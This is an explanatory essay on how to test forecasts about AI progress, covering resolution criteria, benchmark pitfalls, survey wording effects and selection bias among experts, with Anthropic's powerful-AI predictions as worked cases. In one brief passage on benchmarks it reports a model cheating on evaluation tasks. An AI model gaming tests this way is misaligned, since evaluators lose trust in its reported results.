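# Testing forecasts about AI: expert consultation and track records

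## What it means to test a forecast about AI

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by some future time. Governments, investors and research funders act on such forecasts, but few of them can judge the technology themselves. They can test a forecast through expert consultation or by examining the forecaster's track record. Expert consultation means asking people who know the subject, in any form from a conversation to a formal panel. A track record is the full set of a forecaster's past forecasts whose outcomes are now known, including the misses.

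In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in multiple fields within two years. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports his remark alongside two others from the same week. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, said present systems are "nowhere near" human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award, said large language models, the technology behind Claude and its rivals, will never reach it. Suppose an adviser in a science ministry must now decide whether to redraw a ten-year research programme because of Amodei's forecast.

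Whether a forecast can be tested depends partly on its wording. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as thinking that "we may have" AI more capable than everyone in one to two years. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported him as writing that such AI "will arrive" within two years. If January 2028 passes without it, the forecast Fortune reported will be wrong, but the essay's will not, because it allowed for a later arrival.

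### Reasoning, past accuracy and outcome

The adviser could be testing the reasoning behind the forecast, the past accuracy of the person who made it, or the forecast itself once its date arrives.

She can inspect the reasoning today. Amodei's essay cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours at 50% success. She can ask whether success on METR's software tasks carries over to a chemistry laboratory. Amodei also expects AI systems with strong coding and research skills to speed up progress by building their own successors, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that the American research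 organisation RAND published in April 2026. She can accept that this feedback exists and still doubt its speed. Inspecting the reasoning can't settle whether a forecast is true, because a sound argument can end in a false forecast and a bad argument in a true one.

A track record measures a forecaster's past accuracy. Amodei's Davos appearance adds another claim to his, since Kahn reports him also saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, which can be checked a year before the Nobel claim. Here too the exact words matter, because scoring a loose paraphrase tests the journalist's wording rather than the forecaster's claim. In Kahn's paraphrase, 50% of white-collar jobs disappear within five years, whereas the essay, as Axios quotes it, says AI will "disrupt" half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs over one to five years.

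Only the outcome can test the forecast itself, and only if someone has fixed in advance what would count as its coming true. News that arrives before then rarely settles the matter. In *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi reported at Thanksgiving 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the report holds up, it is a strong reason to take Amodei's forecast seriously. It still wouldn't settle the forecast, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize, a human shared in the work, and the proof is in only one field, while the forecast is about "multiple fields".

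An informal interview, a conversation with no fixed sample and no scored answers, is the best of these methods for examining a forecast's reasoning. The adviser can ask an expert which step looks weakest and follow up on the answer, but she will learn little about how often that expert has been right. In a structured panel, many experts give numerical answers to the same precise questions, and the organisers combine the answers by a stated rule. A panel could show her whether two years is a common view or an outlying one. It reveals the experts' reasoning only if the organisers collect written reasons, and their accuracy only later, as the questions come due and the panellists build up track records. A track record is direct evidence of past accuracy, but using it to judge a new forecast assumes that skill at the old questions carries over to the new one. None of these methods can establish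 before January 2028 whether Amodei was right, so until then an adviser would be wrong to write that experts have "confirmed" the forecast when they have only agreed with it.

### The forms a forecast takes

How far a forecast can be tested depends largely on its form. The simplest form is a date. In recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", and listed the properties it meant, including intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. This forecast is nearly checkable, but it lacks a probability, since "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. The company attributed the view to an essay that Amodei published in 2024, but Sarma and colleagues quote a weaker claim from that essay, that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Anthropic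 also writes on its website that it expects systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields "in the next few years", but the page is undated, so the forecast has no deadline.

Hassabis forecast a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, "within the decade". That could mean by 2030 or by early 2036, and Kahn also reports him saying five to ten years. Even if the date were clear, no single outcome could show a 50% forecast to be wrong.

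Panels often combine the two forms by asking for the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public. It was 2028 among superforecasters, who are selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

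A range of dates looks more cautious than a single date and can be harder to prove wrong. In a study of Europe's preparedness, RAND (2025) gave 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier", as a plausible window for AGI. The forecast has no earliest date and assigns no probability to the window, so it would be consistent with AGI arriving in 2027. At a stretch, it would also be consistent with arrival in 2045, because calling a window plausible doesn't rule out later dates.

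Some forecasts about AI are conditional. Sarma and colleagues write that if the long-run growth of time horizons continues, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, and that if the recent acceleration persists, they could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. Such forecasts can be scored only if their conditions hold, so the condition needs to be as checkable as the predicted event.

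A scenario is a story with many steps. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They called it their best guess, in a summary that Manuel posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers can easily mistake the year in such a title for a probability estimate. According to FutureSearch, which co-authored the project's timeline forecast, by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that outdoes the best engineers at an AI company had moved to late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved to early 2032. The chance that every step of a long story comes true is far smaller than the chance of any one step, so a fair test checks each step separately.

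### The basic terms

A forecasting question *resolves* when its outcome becomes clear. Its *resolution criteria* are the written rule for deciding the outcome, and they specify what must happen, by what date, and according to which source. Accuracy, as discussed below, can be measured only on questions that have resolved.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast. It is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

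A *baseline forecast* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", against which to compare a forecaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues give the long-run pace, which METR measured at 50% success, as a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by 31 December, a little over eight months after the survey opened. The experts may have had better reasons for their forecast than extending the trend, but if their median proves right, it will not show that they forecast better than the baseline.

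*Selection bias* is error that arises when the people who answer, or the forecasts counted, differ systematically from those left out. Amodei and LeCun are both eminent, but the adviser would have come home from Davos with opposite advice if she had consulted only one or only the other. Selection bias also affects track records. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that "previous forecasting successes" helped inform *AI 2027*. Those successes may be real, but a list of successes leaves out the misses. *Response bias* is error that comes from how a question is asked, or from what the respondent wants to be seen to say. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the target stays the same.

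### Why AI is a hard case

No forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved on terms the field accepts, so forecasters can't check their accuracy as weather forecasters do every day. Sarma and colleagues consider this the root of the validation problem. Forecasters may have good records on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will reach a given test score by a given year, but nobody yet knows how well those records predict accuracy about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues also write that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who know forecasting. Independent teams have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models that derive AGI dates from trends in computing power.

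In a table of signals, Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions "low" for robustness and the general movement of estimates towards earlier dates "high". The high rating is somewhat doubtful because it rests on surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models having moved together, and Sarma and colleagues treat these as independent. Elsewhere in the same review, they warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If so, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The ratings describe the consistency and independence of each signal, not whether a given year is right.

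Forecasts about AI are also hard to test because forecasters define their targets differently. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two for the same thing. Forecasters also differ over whether they mean the first existence of a capability, its wide use, or its effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. People even disagree about whether AGI already exists. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December 2026, mentions many chief executives who suggest that it does, whereas Hassabis reserves the term for a system with all ("and I mean all") the cognitive capabilities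 of humans.

The review itself needs to be read with care on this point. It states that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. It lists wrong citations and conflated concepts among the faults the researchers had to correct. At least one conflation seems to have survived. The summary says that high-level machine intelligence in expert surveys means machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter, discussing the 2023 survey, defines it as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. These standards are very different, so a reader who wants to use the 2047 figure needs to check the survey for the question respondents saw. The review's other numbers also need to be checked against the papers they come from.

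Benchmark scores are an imperfect substitute for definitions in forecasting questions, partly because AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, too close together for the test to be much use in comparing them. Scores can also rise for reasons other than improved ability, for instance because test questions have leaked into the training data, and developers are sometimes involved in the tests used to judge their models. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only on the day OpenAI announced its model's result. A question that depends on a benchmark score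 can therefore resolve "yes" even if the development the forecaster had in mind hasn't happened.

When a forecaster has a stake in a forecast, an adviser has reason to ask for evidence that someone without a stake can check. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that in November 2026 Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He was speaking in a video for Anthropic's investor roadshow, ahead of a share offering worth some $58 to $64 billion at the expected price. The forecast may still be true, and the head of a laboratory may well have seen results that outsiders have not. Doubters have stakes too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is building an alternative to language models.

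Unlike a weather forecaster, a laboratory head can also influence the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into the field, which can speed up the predicted development. They compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. If Amodei's forecast comes true, part of the reason may be the capital that forecasts like it helped to raise. A scorer who attributes the success entirely to foresight will overrate Amodei's judgment on questions where he has no such influence.

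## Turning a claim into a question that can be settled

The ministry's adviser can't score Amodei's forecast as he worded it, because two people could look at the same laboratories in January 2028 and disagree about whether AI had reached "Nobel-level" research in "multiple fields". She has to rewrite the forecast as a forecasting question with resolution criteria before anyone knows the outcome.

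### The parts of a question

The question needs an observable quantity and a threshold that it must reach. A quantity can be easy to count and still be the wrong one. In 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the share of code is a poor measure of how much more useful work gets done. AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers were committing at the time, yet staff reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

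Reported productivity is closer to what matters, but readers often can't tell what it measures. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos Preview model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered one exact reading of the claim. On this reading, Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical employees did four hours' work in every hour instead of using the model. A question about productivity needs a similarly exact definition.

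The deadline should be a calendar date, since "early 2027" could end in March or in June. The criteria should also name the source that settles the question and a fallback in case that source disappears. Missing data can void even carefully screened questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models draft 14,073 questions on current affairs. Other models then checked whether each draft was ambiguous, whether available sources could resolve it, and whether research and good judgment would improve a forecast on it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. An expert resolved 100 of them by hand and had to annul three because data was missing. A shutdown of the US government had stopped one series, and in the other two cases the permitted sources never published the required figure.

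Human writers have the same trouble. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, about 8% of questions have historically been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for their own system, but the interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the comparison doesn't establish that the system writes better questions. Resolvers also have to open the source a question names. In the same test, the three main resolving agents would have annulled nothing, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

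Finally, the adviser asks the forecaster for a probability if the question is yes-or-no, or for a range with probabilities attached if it is about a date or a quantity. For a date, the range might be given as the years by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. If the deadline is far off, the adviser adds questions that can be settled sooner and on which people who believe the claim and people who doubt it expect different answers.

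### Anthropic's claim of March 2025

A published forecast can leave much of this work to the scorer, as Anthropic's statements about powerful AI show. Anthropic's web page summarising its recommendations gives the date as "late 2026 or early 2027". The formal submission, dated 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), says only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", so a later arrival would not contradict it. The submission also states that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which sets a deadline of January 2029. A scorer has to choose one of these three claims and record its exact words.

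The target is loose too. Besides matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, powerful AI must use the digital tools available to a human worker, reason through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections. None of these properties comes with a test. Redwood's post replaces them with three things that such a system could automate:

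- research and development (R&D) at an AI company, with practically no human help and at least as fast as human labour would manage;
- the R&D work that people can do remotely, within any given company in most of the relevant scientific fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all of them at once, since computing power might run short.

The post's author reads "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year, and takes "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%. On this reading, the claim is clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027.

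This is a large improvement, but the rule is better at establishing a "no" than a "yes". Suppose that in June 2027 AI can run AI research unaided but can't do most office jobs. The claim isn't clearly false, because one condition holds, and the post doesn't state that one is enough to make it true. The post treats the first condition as the minimum and expects employees of AI companies to be able to judge it fairly easily. Outsiders may have to wait, because Anthropic never forecast that it would release the system. A tighter question would cover the first condition alone and name a judge:

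> By 30 June 2027, will any AI system be able to carry out all or nearly all of the R&D at a leading AI company without human help, at least as fast as the company's staff would? METR's first published assessment of this after that date settles the question. If METR has published none by 31 December 2027, three outside researchers, chosen in advance, decide by majority vote, using the public evidence. If they find the evidence insufficient, the question is void.

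If no company discloses such a system, the question is void rather than resolved as "no", because a company could have one and keep it private. The other two conditions need separate questions.

A question can be hard to settle even when it names a judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can only partly check the conclusion. Developer and evaluator can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.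 A question about that threshold could resolve either way unless its criteria specify whose judgment counts.

### Milestones that come due sooner

Redwood's author didn't want to wait until July 2027 and knew of no intermediate predictions from Anthropic except the forecasts about code. The post therefore works backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, using the *AI 2027* scenario as a template. On the author's reading, the scenario reaches that level in September 2027, and the real world of October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI, while Anthropic's date left 17, so the author shortened every remaining step to roughly 60% of its length (17/27).

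| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or virtually all AI R&D |
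| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

These are Redwood's milestones, and Anthropic never endorsed them. If Anthropic expected a sudden breakthrough, missing the early ones would be only weak evidence against its claim. The milestones are useful because the author's own forecast was so different. The author expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast. The author put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, mainly because the claim required progress far above existing trends, including the growth of METR's time horizons. Reaching the June 2026 row would have raised that probability to perhaps 15%.

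The results from 2026 are mixed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast later, close to Redwood's forecast. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that by October, Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That would be far above the September milestone, but METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that employees put little effort into their answers and that individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

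METR's estimate of overall progress is a more serious challenge to the 6%. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Few had forecast this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if METR is right, the part of the speed-up due to AI, about 1.7 times, is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Five months before September 2027 is April 2027, which is inside Anthropic's window, but this assumes that the rest of the scenario also happens five months earlier.

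The evidence on autonomy suggests the opposite. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The December milestone required AI to do virtually all research engineering. AI was far from that when METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, though METR couldn't rule out a late jump. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the time horizon of OpenAI's AI on real research tasks, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

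At the end of 2026, the claim is still open. Most of its window has passed, and six months remain under Redwood's reading. A forecaster starting now would have reason to give it a probability above 6%, because progress sped up more than the trend argument allowed for, but the claim still looks more likely to turn out false than true.

Anthropic's leaders have since given other dates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capability, hold for "only a year or two longer". That puts it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the co-founder Jack Clark has moved his expected date for AI that fully improves itself from 2028 to 2027. His earlier date was later than the company's official one, though the two may not be comparable if he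 means something more demanding than Redwood's first condition. A scorer should log each of these as a new forecast and leave the March 2025 wording unchanged. Otherwise forecasters could keep postponing the date, and the original forecast would never be scored.

### How wording moves the answer

Even when a question is precise, experts' answers depend on how it is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it called "full automation of labor". The combined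 forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get each of the two years, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reaches 50%. Neither year is therefore the answer of a typical respondent.

The order of the dates is odd. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better can also do every occupation, so full automation should come at the same time or sooner. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey rules this out, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". (It also settles which of the review's two definitions of high-level machine intelligence belongs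 to the 2047 figure: the demanding one, about every task.)

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the first asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgeon, may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

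A smaller change to the question, which kept the event and its definition the same, also had a large effect. The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. It asked the other half how probable high-level machine intelligence would be after a given number of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

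A change in wording can therefore move a survey date by decades, even if no one has learned anything new about AI. The statistical interval around 2047 doesn't include this uncertainty, since it reflects mainly how many people answered. If the adviser runs her own survey, she should describe the event in at least two ways and ask people whose answers conflict to explain why. Changes over time are more reliable than the dates, provided the wording stays fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% point moved earlier in both versions, but by very different amounts (13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations).

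She also needs to date the answers by when people gave them. The 2023 answers appeared in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026.

### Benchmarks as a source of resolution

Even when a computer produces a benchmark score and nobody has to interpret a definition, much of the ambiguity remains in how the test is run and the scores are analysed. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's progress had doubled. The Indian Express gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic's report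 on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, according to Infobae, and METR's figure is higher because it counts unreleased models. The question "Did Anthropic's progress speed up by at least half?" would resolve "yes" on some of these numbers and "no" on others. Its criteria would have to specify the index, the models, the baseline period, and whether the central estimate alone decides.

The test setup can matter as much as the analysis. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. A question about whether any model would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would have had two defensible answers that day. If the question is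 meant to compare developers, the criteria should name the standard setup. If it is about the most a system can do with any help, they should accept the best verified score.

METR got three different time horizons for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. A question writer has to choose in advance whether to count such runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Counting them as failures makes sense if the forecast is about useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that passes a test without doing the task.

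Some benchmarks contain wrong answers. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems were 27.6% of the set, so the known faults affect about a sixth of it. A model could solve every problem correctly and still score below 90%, or score above 90% because it had seen the expected solutions in training. Before setting a threshold, the adviser should find out what score a perfect solver would get.

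Publishers also correct their tests. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. A 2025 forecast about that tier therefore refers to a test that has since changed. The criteria should name the version and state whether a corrected version replaces it. This may not be enough for distant deadlines, since Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A question due in 2030 needs a successor test or a panel of judges as a fallback.

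## Choosing which experts to ask

The adviser's choice of experts matters because experts on AI disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from more than 300 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Disagreement between the experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by 2040. The median forecast was 60%, but the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the most doubtful quarter gave 30% or less.

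If the adviser picked three of these experts at random, she would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of missing everyone in the most doubtful quarter. But advisers rarely pick at random, and their samples can be one-sided for several reasons. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to publish their dates. Interviewers ask people they know, who then recommend their friends. Busy and sceptical people decline interviews, and employees of AI companies have money and reputation at stake.

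### Optimists enter the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that people's expectations about AI depend partly on what they know about it and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress have more reason to work in AI, and those who think human-level AI is near have more reason to specialise in AGI. AI experts would then predict human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random, and AGI researchers would predict it soonest. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, and has little force when an expert follows an explicit procedure that others can check for this bias.

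The evidence comes from predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The median AGI researcher there expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else appeared to be several decades larger, but the samples were small and some people were hard to classify. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers.

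These differences distort pooled predictions mainly because the groups don't contribute predictions in proportion to their size. AGI researchers were a small part of the field but supplied 13 of the collection's 41 statements since 2000, almost a third, while other AI researchers supplied 16. AI Impacts therefore expected pooled predictions to be too early "by roughly decades".

AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as upper limits on the bias. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers work on AGI and expect human-level AI 20 years sooner than their colleagues, without knowing any more about it. The field's average is then 2 years earlier than the colleagues' average. Relative to the field's average, the AGI researchers are 18 years too early and their colleagues are 2 years too late, so the smaller group accounts for most of the 20-year gap.

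The assumption that AGI researchers know no more than their colleagues is weak. They may expect human-level AI sooner because they have studied the question more closely, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. Wishful thinking could also explain their earlier forecasts. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what researchers believed before they chose their specialism, or waiting to see which group was right.

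### Short timelines get into print

Published predictions could lean early even if the field had no excess of optimists. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have reason to mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only dates before 2050 and might conclude that the writers agree. People who expect AI within a decade are also more worried about it than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more.

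People who collect forecasts can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but left out Kapor's.

These effects should be weaker in surveys, because people usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, answering takes far less effort than writing a book, and an anonymous answer brings no publicity. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the median predicted date in surveys is less than a decade later than the median in public statements.

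The oldest survey shows the contrast most clearly. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists 63 answers:

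| Years until adult human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Early AI researchers have a reputation for much greater confidence. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from Coefficient Giving, cites a later account that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Nine years later, only one of the 63 respondents thought ten years would be enough. Researchers may have learned from slow progress, which would explain part of the difference. But Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that MIRI's collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The generation's reputation therefore rests on a few people who chose to make public predictions.

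The poll is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Stuart calls it "a single datapoint", and the answer options were coarse, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have chosen 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie wrote little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, so nobody can check how the pollsters chose the 67 scientists or how many others declined. The respondents were still too optimistic, since 37 of the 63 chose 50 years or less, or 2022 at the latest, and no AI system that year had the general intelligence of an adult.

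### What the later record leaves of the argument

On recent benchmarks, experts have made the opposite error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark results suggest that the median expert on the panel substantially underestimates progress. The Millennium Prize question may be another example. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the prize problems, so if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, the event happened about 13 years before the deadline the experts were considering.

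This record counts against using the selection argument to correct forecasts, because moving the experts' benchmark forecasts to later dates to allow for their optimism would have made them less accurate. It doesn't refute the argument itself, which is about differences between groups. A field can attract optimists and still be too cautious if its members share some other error, such as underestimating compounding growth.

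It also gives some support to the rival explanation, that insiders expect more progress because of their expertise. The panel includes about 1,400 members of the American public, who predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. Where progress exceeded the experts' forecasts, it usually exceeded the public's by more. On those questions, the insiders' higher expectations seem to have reflected knowledge as well as temperament.

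But benchmarks are narrow, and most of these questions cover a few years. Whether AI can do Nobel-level research in several sciences also depends on many other things, such as how fast laboratories can run experiments. Researchers who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still overestimate progress toward that kind of research. The selection argument is therefore a good reason for the adviser to consult people outside AI as well as inside it, but it doesn't justify adding twenty years to the date an AI researcher gives.

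### Acquaintances and refusals

People who run a survey can add their own bias by asking whoever is easiest to reach. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reports a poll whose respondents included people at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one of which Müller and Bostrom had organised. These attendees were easy for them to reach, but a comment under Stuart's post describes participants in AGI conferences as "extremely self-selected".

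Recommendations can make a small sample even more one-sided. Suppose half of all experts expect AGI soon, and experts recommend someone who shares their view 80% of the time. An interviewer starts with one expert who expects AGI soon, then interviews nine people that expert recommends. On average, 8.2 of the ten will expect AGI soon. If each person instead recommends only the next one, the average falls to 6.2, because the chain has more chances to cross to the other group. An interviewer who has to rely on recommendations should therefore follow long chains from several starting points.

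Refusals are harder to detect, because people who decline leave little record of their opinions. One anonymous respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll wrote, "I have no interest or opinion about the above questions" (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*). Most people who feel that way probably never reply.

Grace and colleagues took unusual care over these problems in their 2023 survey. They listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 names, rather than asking people they knew. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%, which is normal for an expert survey of this size.

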